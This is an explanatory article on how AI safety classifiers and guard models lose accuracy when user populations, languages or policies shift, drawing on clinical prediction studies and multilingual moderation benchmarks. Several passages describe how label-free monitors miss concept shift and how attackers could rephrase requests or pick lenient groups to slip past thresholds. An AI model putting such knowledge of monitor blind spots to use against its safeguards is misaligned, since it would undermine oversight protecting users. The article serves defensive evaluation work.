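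Fitting a slope too would reveal the problem here, because the slope would be negative, at about −1.06. But the slope can be exactly 1 even when the relationship has changed. Suppose each score covers two topics instead of one. The topics that score 2% have true harm rates of 0.5% and 3.5%, and those that score 10% have true rates of 1.5% and 18.5%. The average true rate at each score equals the score, so the fitted intercept is 0, the slope is 1 and the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Yet the classifier ranks a topic with a 1.5% harm rate above one with a 3.5% rate.

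Opposite errors also cancel out in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the Framingham risk score, which predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, on 1.1 million women. Overall, the score predicted only 3% more cases than occurred, but it overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74. An intercept adjustment would have changed almost nothing. Another score, QRISK2, had a similar overall error of 1% but was accurate in every age group.

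A check on the average can also miss changes over time. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, 2023) studied 1,010 prediction tasks, each defined by a medical outcome and a year. For each task, they compared a model trained on the previous year's data with one trained on the current year's, testing both on current patients. The older model was clearly worse across the whole population in 9.7% of the tasks, but it was clearly worse for some subgroup in 93.0%. The 93.0% figure probably overstates the practical problem, because they searched for the subgroups where the older model did worst. Their search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup, so nobody could have identified some of these patients in advance.

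### One threshold across many kinds of text

A safety detector can meet its target false-positive rate on average even when hardly any group of users experiences that rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2026. Its detector learns what safe text looks like from a chat model's internal activity, without any harmful examples. It groups similar safe examples into clusters, then scores a new example by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. A high score means the example is unusual for that cluster.

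With Llama-3-8B as the chat model, they set one threshold that flagged 5% of safe items overall. In 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe items, the threshold was higher than every safe score, so the detector flagged no safe items. In seven clusters, it was below the median safe score, so the detector flagged more than half of them. If a new product's users mostly wrote text from those seven clusters, the company would see false-positive rates above 50% from a threshold it had set for 5%. If they wrote text from those 71 clusters instead, it would see no false positives and might not notice that the threshold was too lenient.

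Chen, Kur and colleagues then added harmless text from two sources that the detector had not seen in training. With this text included, AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six chat models. It was below 0.5 for three of them, which means unfamiliar harmless text tended to score higher than harmful text. Raising the threshold to stop these false alarms would catch even less of the harmful text, a risk that Chen, Kur and colleagues also note.

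This is covariate shift rather than concept shift, because the new text would have been just as harmless in the old population. But a high score used to suggest harm, and in the new traffic it often means only that the text is unfamiliar. Adjusting a global intercept and slope can't fix this because it doesn't change how the texts rank.

Fitting a separate intercept and slope for each cluster can change a detector's AUROC. Harmful items and unfamiliar harmless items were concentrated in different clusters, so lowering scores in the harmless clusters had little effect on the scores of harmful items. One detector's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. Across the calibrated detectors tested, the false-positive rate on benign text fell from between 12% and 92% to at most 4.1%.

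The paper describes this as calibration on 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, but it takes more data than those percentages suggest. One cluster alone contained 60,372 harmful items, so 1% of it is about 600 labels, and the fit also used half of the familiar safe data. The calibration and test items came from the same sources, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new coefficients would work in yet another population. With 50 to 200 clusters per model, the procedure fits between 100 and 400 coefficients, which makes it closer to a revision than to the one-number fix it replaces.

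### An intercept that reduced review and released patients at risk

A prevalence correction can also make an automated decision more dangerous while the usual summary figure barely changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using models that predict whether lung-cancer patients will die within two years. They trained the models on one group of patients and applied them to another 123, of whom 28 died.

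The system uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The set can contain "dies", "survives", both or neither, and a threshold is chosen so that it contains the true outcome for at least 90% of patients. The system releases a patient without human review only if the set contains only "survives". A safety classifier makes a similar decision when it passes a request without human review.

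In each of 200 random splits, they fitted an intercept on 31 patients, set the threshold on another 31 and counted the results on the remaining 61. They also tried separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived. The table gives averages over the splits.

| Model and method | Patients sent for review | Patients who died, share released without review |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model, no correction | 100% | 0% |
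| Clinical model, new intercept | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical model, separate thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Radiomics model, no correction | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Radiomics model, new intercept | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Radiomics model, separate thresholds | 98.0% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the new intercept more than halved the number of reviews, but the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Marginal coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the true outcome, hardly changed (from 91.7% to 91.0%), so a hospital that tracked only coverage and workload would have considered the correction a success.

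Coverage could stay stable because most patients survived. If a share $\pi$ of patients die and the sets are wrong for at most a share $\alpha$ of all patients, the sets must include "dies" for at least this share of those who die:

$$\max\{0,\ 1-\alpha/\pi\}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\pi$ at 22.8%, the guarantee covers only 56% of deaths. For a safety classifier with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives zero. A classifier that labeled every request harmless would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all the harm.

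The audit doesn't establish that the relationship between the inputs and death changed, and Li, Liu and colleagues don't assume that it changed or that it stayed the same. The new intercept only moved the system from reviewing everyone to relying on a weak ranking. With it, the clinical model released 57.5% of all patients and 39% of those who died, which is only a little better than releasing patients at random. The radiomics model was just as risky before the correction as after it, so the new intercept didn't make it dangerous.

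Separate thresholds protected the patients who died, but only by sending nearly everyone to review. At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine deaths in the sample used to set the threshold. With fewer, it sends every patient to review. Samples of 31 patients included about seven deaths on average, and doubling the sample to 61 still left 85% of patients in review. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of deaths, though the clinical model's weak ranking probably contributed. A company that wanted to limit misses to 1% with this method would need at least 99 harmful examples. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, it would have to label about 99,000 random requests to find that many.

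The numbers are very uncertain. The 200 splits reuse the same 123 patients, and among those who died, the share that the corrected clinical model released had a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points across splits.

### A calibrated prediction of the wrong outcome

Recalibration makes a score agree with its labels, but this doesn't help if the labels measure something other than harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

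The algorithm's score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs.

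*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) notes, in describing the study, that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a check against costs would not have found the disparity. Refitting the intercept to costs, even separately for each group, would therefore have changed little. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

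The repair changed what the algorithm predicted. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

A company can make the same mistake with a safety classifier if it trains or recalibrates the classifier on a substitute for harm, such as user reports. Suppose users of one product report half of all harmful replies, while users of another report only a tenth, perhaps because many of the second product's users wanted the harmful answer. A score that correctly predicts a 2% chance of a report then corresponds to a 4% chance of harm in the first product and a 20% chance in the second. Collecting more reports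 would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal this difference.

### When a new baseline is enough

The best evidence for simple corrections comes from a model that predicts deaths among women with breast cancer. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* (Snell, Hua and colleagues, 2016) used data on 7,435 patients from eight countries, repeatedly building the model on seven and testing it on the eighth. The effects of the inputs, such as tumour size and grade, were similar whichever country was left out, but the underlying death rate differed.

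When all countries shared an average baseline, the calibration slope was close to 1 on average but varied widely. Riley and colleagues report that the slope would be expected to fall between 0.41 and 1.58 in 95% of new countries. When each country had its own baseline, that range narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08, and the share of the variation between countries that chance could not explain fell from 98% to 35%. The model's ranking performance stayed about the same, with an average AUROC-like statistic of 0.71.

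Snell and colleagues also estimated the chance that the model would perform well in a new country, which they defined as a ranking statistic of at least 0.7 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The chance was 22% with an average baseline, 67% with a country-specific baseline, and 15% with the baseline of the nearest country in the data. The 67% may be somewhat optimistic, because they estimated each new baseline on the same patients they used to test it.

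This improvement in the slope doesn't carry over directly to a guard model, because adding a constant to the model's log-odds can't change its calibration slope. The breast-cancer model predicts deaths over time. Its slope compares predicted and observed death rates that include the baseline, so an incorrect baseline could distort the slope.

The second model that Snell and colleagues tested is a closer match because it is an ordinary logistic regression. It diagnoses blood clots in the leg from a patient's sex, recent surgery and calf swelling. With a new intercept, the expected range for the ratio of predicted to actual cases in a new population narrowed from between 0.41 and 2.54 to between 1.05 and 1.14. But the interval for the slope hardly changed (0.59 to 1.38 before, 0.60 to 1.35 after), and the chance of good performance was only 3%. The model still needed better inputs, even though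 the new intercept had corrected the number of predicted cases.

Sometimes even the baseline needs little adjustment. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (2026) tested an online tool on 221,636 Dutch patients and found an intercept error of 0.13 and a slope of 1.01. The figures for 84,928 Swedish patients were 0.04 and 1.05. The Dutch intercept error was a little larger, at 0.20, for patients with one type of tumour.

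### Conditions for stopping at an intercept

If only prevalence has changed, adjusting the intercept is enough. A company rarely knows that this is the case, but the reason for the change is a clue. An identity check that drives away malicious users may leave the remaining requests largely unchanged. A new tool, a new group of experts or a new method of attack is more likely to change which requests are dangerous.

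The company should then compare predicted and observed harm within each topic, language and type of account, as well as overall. In the two-topic example, 200 random labels from each topic would be plenty. Reviewers would find about 40 harmful requests in topic A, where the recalibrated classifier predicts about 9, and about 8 in topic B, where it predicts 39. If harm were a hundred times rarer, finding as many harmful requests would take 20,000 labels per topic. Formal tests can make such comparisons more rigorous, but they still need enough harmful examples.

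The labels also have to come from the new users and measure the harm that the company wants to prevent, under the new product's policy. A baseline taken from a similar product may be no better than the nearest country's baseline was for the breast-cancer model.

The ranking also has to be good enough at the threshold in use. AUROC alone can't establish this, since detectors with a high AUROC have missed almost all attacks in some families after a threshold reset. The company should count misses separately for each important kind of harm, using labels it didn't use to fit the intercept. The prostate-cancer model met a similar standard, because it ranked patients no better after a full revision than with only a new intercept.

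When groups differ only in their level of harm, the company can give each group its own intercept. This fully corrects the predictions in the two-topic example, and Snell and colleagues did the same for countries. Chance can distort the estimates for small groups, so Chen, Kur and colleagues pull each cluster's coefficients towards a fit on all the data. Separate intercepts carry a risk in AI that they don't carry in medicine, because attackers can choose their group. Once the pharmacy assistant treats dose questions more leniently, scammers and poisoners have a reason to phrase their requests as dose questions, and the relationship may change again.

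## Which tests show what has changed?

Before choosing between a new intercept, separate intercepts for each group and a full revision, a company has to find out what has changed: the mix of requests, the relationship between requests and harm, or the policy. Any of these can lower the same performance figure, so no single test can separate them. A sequence of tests can narrow the possibilities:

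1. Label some old items again under the new policy.
2. Compare AUROC in the two populations.
3. Estimate the calibration intercept and slope, with intervals.
4. Draw calibration curves for all items and for subgroups.
5. Train a model to tell source items from target items.
6. Reweight the source items to the target's case mix, and compare the performance this predicts with actual performance.
7. Test whether particular inputs carry different weight.

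Training the model in step 5 and making the prediction in step 6 require no labels from the target population. Everything else that concerns the target requires labels for a random sample of its items, or for a sample with known selection probabilities.

### Checking the labels and the ranking

Reviewers should relabel a few hundred source items under the new policy, without seeing the old labels. If many labels change, part of the apparent drop in performance comes from the change in policy. Reviewers also disagree when the policy stays the same, so they should relabel some items under the old policy to measure how often that happens.

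Labeling target items under both policies also helps. If the classifier does as well as before against the old policy's labels, the new requests aren't the problem, and the company can relabel its old training data under the new policy and retrain. If both policies give the same labels, they agree only on the kinds of item in the sample. A sample of a few hundred everyday requests could easily include none covered by a new rule on drug doses.

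A fall in AUROC shows that the classifier ranks the new items less well, but not why. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each to a third of the source items. Its AUROC is 0.86. If the target population has more borderline cases, so that 80% of items score 0.5 and 10% get each of the other two scores, AUROC falls to 0.64 even though the scores are still perfectly calibrated.

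A stable AUROC doesn't rule out a change in performance either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that AUROC measures how an ideally calibrated version of a model's scores would perform, rather than how its actual scores perform. Better ranking on one topic can also hide worse ranking on another.

### Four levels of calibration

With labels from the target population, the company can diagnose what has changed by fitting an intercept alone and then an intercept and slope together, as it would for recalibration. A clear intercept error with a slope near 1 is consistent with a change in the overall level of harm, while a slope far from 1 means that correcting the intercept alone won't be enough.

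The sign of the intercept is easy to misread. *Perioperative risk scores* follows the usual convention, in which a positive value means that outcomes are more common than predicted, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation. Comparing the average prediction with the observed rate shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

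The confidence intervals matter as much as the estimates. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a recommendation of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for testing a model, and warns that results can be imprecise even with larger samples.

An acceptable intercept and slope still leave room for serious errors. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

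| Level | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the overall rate of harm | Compare the two numbers |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Fit a logistic regression |
| Moderate | Of all items that score $r$, a share $r$ is harmful | Draw a calibration curve |
| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of inputs | Draw curves for subgroups, which is only a partial check |

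Moderate calibration is calibration in the usual sense. Strong calibration requires $P(y=1\mid x)=s(x)$ for every input $x$, which is stricter because many inputs share a score. With its new intercept, the classifier whose two topics changed places had mean calibration but not weak calibration. The classifier in the four-topic example reached moderate but not strong calibration.

Only strong calibration is sure to hold under covariate shift, as the example of toxicology questions and everyday requests with the same score showed. But according to the abstract, strong calibration "occurs only in utopia", and free text has far too many possible inputs to check. A miscalibrated subgroup in the target population is therefore weak evidence of concept shift unless the same subgroup was well calibrated in the source population.

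The malnutrition study tested a model already in use in a hospital system on subgroups defined by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type. It resampled the data 100 times to get intervals and corrected for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, a company that tests 20 unaffected subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

Some parts of the curve matter more than others. Flores and colleagues note that a decision at a given threshold requires only that each score be on the same side of the threshold as the actual risk. If a company blocks requests at a 10% risk, scoring a request at 60% when its actual risk is 80% doesn't change whether it is blocked.

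### Separating case mix from a changed relationship

To test whether the inputs differ, a company can pool source and target items and train a second model, called a domain classifier, to predict which group each item came from. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out items means that this model found no difference, though a better model might. A high AUROC means that the inputs differ, but not that the difference worsens the safety classifier's performance.

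Tests for any difference at all can raise many needless alarms. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran one such test on seven shifts that lowered a model's accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. It raised an alarm in nearly every trial on five of them.

Medical researchers use the same idea to interpret a model's results in new patients. In a 2015 framework, Debray and colleagues first measure how alike the old and new samples are. They fit a "membership model" that predicts which sample a patient came from, and they compare the average and spread of the predicted risks. Testing the model on the new sample then shows whether its performance can be reproduced in similar patients or, if the samples differ, whether the model can be transported to different ones. A poor result in a sample with the same case mix points to a changed relationship between the predictors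 and the outcome, or to a model that was overfitted.

Their membership model uses the outcome as well as the predictors. For a guard model, fitting one version with the harm labels and one without is useful. If two populations have the same $P(y\mid x)$, adding an item's label to its text doesn't help predict which population it came from. If the labels do help, $P(y\mid x)$ has changed, although a shift in prevalence alone would also make them help.

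The domain classifier also provides the weights for step 6. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability it gives that item $x$ came from the target, and the pool contains $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target items, each source item gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\cdot\frac{n_S}{n_T}$$

This weight estimates how many times more common such an item is in the target. The weighted error rate on labelled source items is the error rate that the new case mix alone would produce. If the actual error rate in the target is close to that, a changed relationship is unlikely to be the main problem. If it is much higher, case mix can't be the whole explanation.

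The calculation fails for items that never occurred in the source, because no weight can turn zero examples into some. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the populations only on a "shared" mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Let $e_S(x)$ and $e_T(x)$ be the classifier's error rates on input $x$ in the source and the target. The rise in the average error then splits into three parts:

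$$\underbrace{E_{\text{shared}}[e_S]-E_{\text{source}}[e_S]}_{\text{more of the hard cases}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{shared}}[e_T-e_S]}_{\text{changed relationship}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{target}}[e_T]-E_{\text{shared}}[e_T]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts add up to the whole rise. Each part suggests a different repair. If the first part is large, reweighting the old training data may be enough. If the middle part is large, the company needs new labels or new inputs. If the last part is large, it needs to collect examples of the unfamiliar cases.

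Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education reached 70% in Maryland. This shows that the method can find a cause the researchers already knew about, but it doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

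Two further tests distinguished between kinds of input shift. In one, the training data contained nobody over 25. Most of the drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar cases, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other, the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The split between loss from changed inputs and loss from a changed relationship between inputs and labels also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues tested a training method for a satellite-image classifier that makes the internal features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The loss from changed inputs fell, but the loss from the changed relationship grew, and overall performance was no better. A company that runs a domain classifier on a guard model's internal features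 could find little difference between old and new inputs because those features omit what has changed.

### Finding the inputs that changed

If the relationship has changed, the next step is to find which inputs now mean something different. The direct test keeps the old log-odds fixed and uses target labels to estimate a correction for each input, much like the option between recalibration and full revision. If a correction is clearly different from zero, that input now carries more or less weight. Closed testing compares sets of these corrections. Exam designers use a similar comparison, called differential item functioning, to find questions that work differently for different groups.

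With many inputs and few labels, chance will produce some large corrections. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents SGShift, which penalizes the total size of the corrections, setting most of them to exactly zero. One version also gives each input a synthetic copy that has no real relation to the outcome, then selects only inputs that do clearly better than their copies. In tests on hospital data where some inputs' relationships to the outcome had been artificially changed, this version found more than half of those inputs with 100 target patients and more than 85% with 500. For rare harms, a company would need many more labels.

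Lyu and colleagues also tested reweighting on three medical datasets with real shifts. Correcting for case mix recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and sometimes lowered performance further. They conclude that covariate shift alone can't explain the drops, though they note that their samples were probably too small for the weighting to work well.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for groups in which accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The analyst sets that amount and the smallest group size to consider. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it, so that the search doesn't create false findings. It tests separately for covariate shift and for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, then checks whether a change in a few named inputs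 could explain the result.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of ability to pay. In a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop in any group. A similar error could affect a guard model if one product sends it the whole conversation and another sends only the last message.

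The second stage of SHIFT flags an input as a possible explanation when the data do not show that the explanation is inadequate. With a small sample, many wrong explanations pass this test, so the flagged inputs are candidates to investigate.

### Why some changes are invisible without labels

No monitor that receives only inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose that in January a thousand users claim to be toxicologists, and all of them are. In June, a thousand users send the same texts, but half are poisoners. A monitor without labels receives only the texts and values calculated from them, such as the classifier's scores, and these are the same in both months. Any rule that raises an alarm in June would therefore also have raised one in January.

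The same argument works when the texts are random draws. If $P_S(x)=P_T(x)$, a monitor's output has the same distribution in both populations, and so

$$P_T(\text{alarm})=P_S(\text{alarm})$$

The chance of detecting the shift equals the false-alarm rate. More unlabelled data or a cleverer monitor can't change this.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this case with a monitor that checks for failures in models that classify rows of data, without needing labels for new rows. They left the rows of ten datasets alone and swapped the meaning of the classes, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, the monitor's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling had slightly altered the rows. When they instead changed the proportions of the classes, which usually alters the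 inputs, the monitor detected the shift with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets.

The proof guarantees the first result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the monitor had no hidden access to labels. Real concept shifts often change the inputs as well as the correct labels. If poisoners start claiming to be toxicologists, such claims will probably become more common, and a monitor may detect the increase, but it still can't show whether the new claims are honest.

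### The sequence on an invented guard model

Suppose a company moves a guard model from general chat to a medical assistant. The numbers are invented, and harm is more common than in most products to keep the samples small. The classifier gives only two scores, 1% and 40%, and flags items that score 40%. Reviewers have labelled 20,000 source items and a random 10,000 target items. The "expected" column applies the source harm rates to the target's mix of requests.

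| Request and score | Source items (harmful) | Target items | Harmful, expected | Harmful, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 1% | 15,500 (155) | 1,900 | 19 | 20 |
| Everyday, 40% | 500 (200) | 100 | 40 | 38 |
| Medical, 1% | 2,500 (25) | 3,600 | 36 | 34 |
| Medical, 40% | 500 (200) | 400 | 160 | 158 |
| Medical with a professional claim, 1% | 900 (9) | 3,800 | 38 | 190 |
| Medical with a professional claim, 40% | 100 (40) | 200 | 80 | 84 |

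Reviewers relabel 500 source items under the new policy and change no more labels than when they relabel the same items under the old one, so a difference in policy is unlikely to be the cause.

*AUROC.* It falls from 0.83 to 0.75, which could still be due to harder cases.

When the company fits only the intercept, it is 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), so harm is more common than predicted. When the company fits both the intercept and the slope, the slope is 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81). Recalibrating with the intercept and slope fitted together would raise the lower score to 2.6%, leave the higher one at 40%, and put the overall calibration curve on the diagonal.

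Subgroup curves show that 5.0% of low-scoring requests with a professional claim are harmful (4.3% to 5.7%), compared with about 1% of other low-scoring requests. The recalibrated score of 2.6% would be wrong for both groups.

The domain classifier separates the two populations with an AUROC of 0.82, so their inputs differ a lot, but every kind of request occurs in both and reweighting is possible.

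*Reweighting.* The new case mix alone would have produced an AUROC of 0.85. It explains one kind of error and not the other:

| Per 10,000 requests | Source | Expected from the new mix | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 330 | 420 | 420 |
| Harmful requests missed | 95 | 93 | 244 |

The extra false alarms come from the larger share of medical questions. Misses rose because low-scoring professional claims are harmful more often than the source data predicted. Reviewers found 190 harmful items among these claims, compared with an expected 38. The expected figure rests on only nine harmful source items and could plausibly be anything from 17 to 72, but even 72 is well below what reviewers found.

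*Changed weights.* Among low-scoring medical requests in the source population, a professional claim made no difference to the odds of harm. In the target population, it multiplies those odds by about 5.5. The interval for this change is wide, from roughly 2.4 to 13, but it excludes 1, the value that would mean no change.

The company decides to revise the classifier rather than set a new threshold or intercept. Flagging every request with a professional claim would catch the 190 missed requests but also block 3,610 harmless ones that now pass. The revision will add an input that might separate honest claims from false ones, such as whether the user has verified a professional licence. The company collects most of its new labels from low-scoring requests with a claim. Until the revised classifier passes a test on fresh target items, unverified users who make such claims get only general safety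 information about poisons.

### Where the medical analogy weakens

The invented example was easy to diagnose because someone had thought to record professional claims. A medical model usually has a short list of named inputs, such as age and blood pressure, while a guard model reads free text. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests converting text into a small set of numerical features or recognisable concepts, and notes that analysing text directly needs more work. SGShift's tests used only data in tables.

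Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a classifier of toxic online comments, which is close to a guard model. They compared comments that mention women with all other comments, using 768 numbers that the classifier computes from each comment. Accuracy was only 1.3% lower on the comments that mention women, but SHIFT found a group of comments on which covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than 5%. It found no significant evidence of a changed relationship (p = 0.83), which doesn't prove that there was none. The 768 numbers have no names, so the second stage couldn't identify what had changed. The researchers instead read the comments themselves and used GPT-4o, and found more discussion of politics, society, race and identity in the affected group. This plausibly explains the drop, but they had no statistical test for it.

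Free text also makes reweighting harder. A domain classifier can use greetings, formatting or a product's name to separate the two populations almost perfectly. A few source items then receive nearly all the weight, even if the differences are unrelated to harm. Removing such clues helps, but someone has to judge which ones are irrelevant.

Attackers can also rephrase their requests in response to the classifier, so a diagnosis describes how users behaved before the repair. After the repair, the company needs to label new requests, including the kinds that the diagnosis found safe, since attackers may have switched to them.

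Finally, a company can lower its measured miss rate just by changing its policy to permit more requests, even if as many people get hurt as before. Hospital deaths, by contrast, are defined the same way everywhere. To distinguish a policy change from a real improvement, the company can use a fixed set of items labelled under one unchanging policy.

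## What happens when the new users write in another language or dialect?

Language is probably the best-documented change of population, because researchers can give a tool the same request in many languages and compare the results. A new language may only shift a classifier's scores, which a new threshold can correct, but it may also leave the classifier unable to tell harmful text from harmless text, in which case no threshold helps. Early research on English dialects also found a problem with the labels themselves.

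### Labels that penalise a dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets correlated with surface markers of African American English. Models trained on these datasets learned the same bias and labelled tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least part of the bias came from the labelling. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked higher toxicity ratings for the dialect to annotators' racist beliefs. The annotators' race made no difference to those ratings, so recruiting annotators by race alone might not remove the bias.

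Recalibrating on the same labels can't correct this bias, just as refitting the health-care algorithm to costs would not have corrected its predictions of illness. The company first needs annotators who know the dialect to relabel a sample.

Revising the model can also help. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic text while suppressing dialect cues. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss in overall performance. But Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, also found dialect bias in newer tools called reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English.

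### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested whether five open moderation systems could tell hateful statements from harmless look-alikes. The hateful statements contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The look-alikes included replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Native speakers wrote or validated the cases in every language.

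The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's AUROC with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which is the average of their true-positive rate and the share of harmless cases they labelled correctly. The comparison makes sense because the two measures are equal for a yes-or-no verdict, where ties count half:

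$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})+\tfrac12\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big]=\frac{\text{TPR}+1-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the annotators, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The systems matched the annotators there mainly because the French cases were contested.

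The table shows some of the results at each system's default setting.

| System and language | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hateful statements missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier, Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard, English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard, Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
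| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |

### What coupling shows about the threshold

Suppose a classifier ranks text equally well in every language, but its scores run higher in some languages than in others. With a single threshold, the high-scoring languages get more false positives and fewer misses than the low-scoring ones, so the two error rates are negatively correlated across languages. Sabadin and colleagues call a strong negative correlation "coupling". Coupling suggests that a setting such as the threshold's position determines which kind of error each language gets.

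The toxicity classifier had a correlation of −0.73. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 was lenient in French and strict in Portuguese. Separate thresholds for each language could even out the errors, but the classifier would still be almost useless for this task because its AUROC did not exceed 0.64 in any language. Coupling therefore needs to be read alongside AUROC, which shows whether a better threshold could help.

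The word list had an even stronger correlation, −0.91, for a different reason. Many more of its English words than its Arabic words matched the test cases. It flagged 4.3% of the harmless Arabic cases and missed every hateful one. The company would have to add vocabulary, since a word list has no scores to recalibrate.

A lack of coupling doesn't prove that a classifier works. The small Qwen3Guard model had a correlation of only −0.23, but its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.73. PolyGuard had a positive correlation of 0.65 without Hindi, partly because Arabic had unusually high rates of both errors. Moving the threshold for Arabic would reduce one error and increase the other. But the correlation is fragile with so few languages, and including Hindi reduced it to 0.24, which chance could easily explain.

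The larger Qwen3Guard model did little better than the small one in the worst-served languages, Arabic and Hindi. AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average over the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The Hindi results also show that the false-positive rate can be misleading by itself. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, so a company that tracked only false positives would think it served its Hindi users best. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual guard models, reduces this risk by highlighting low false-positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the unsafe items.

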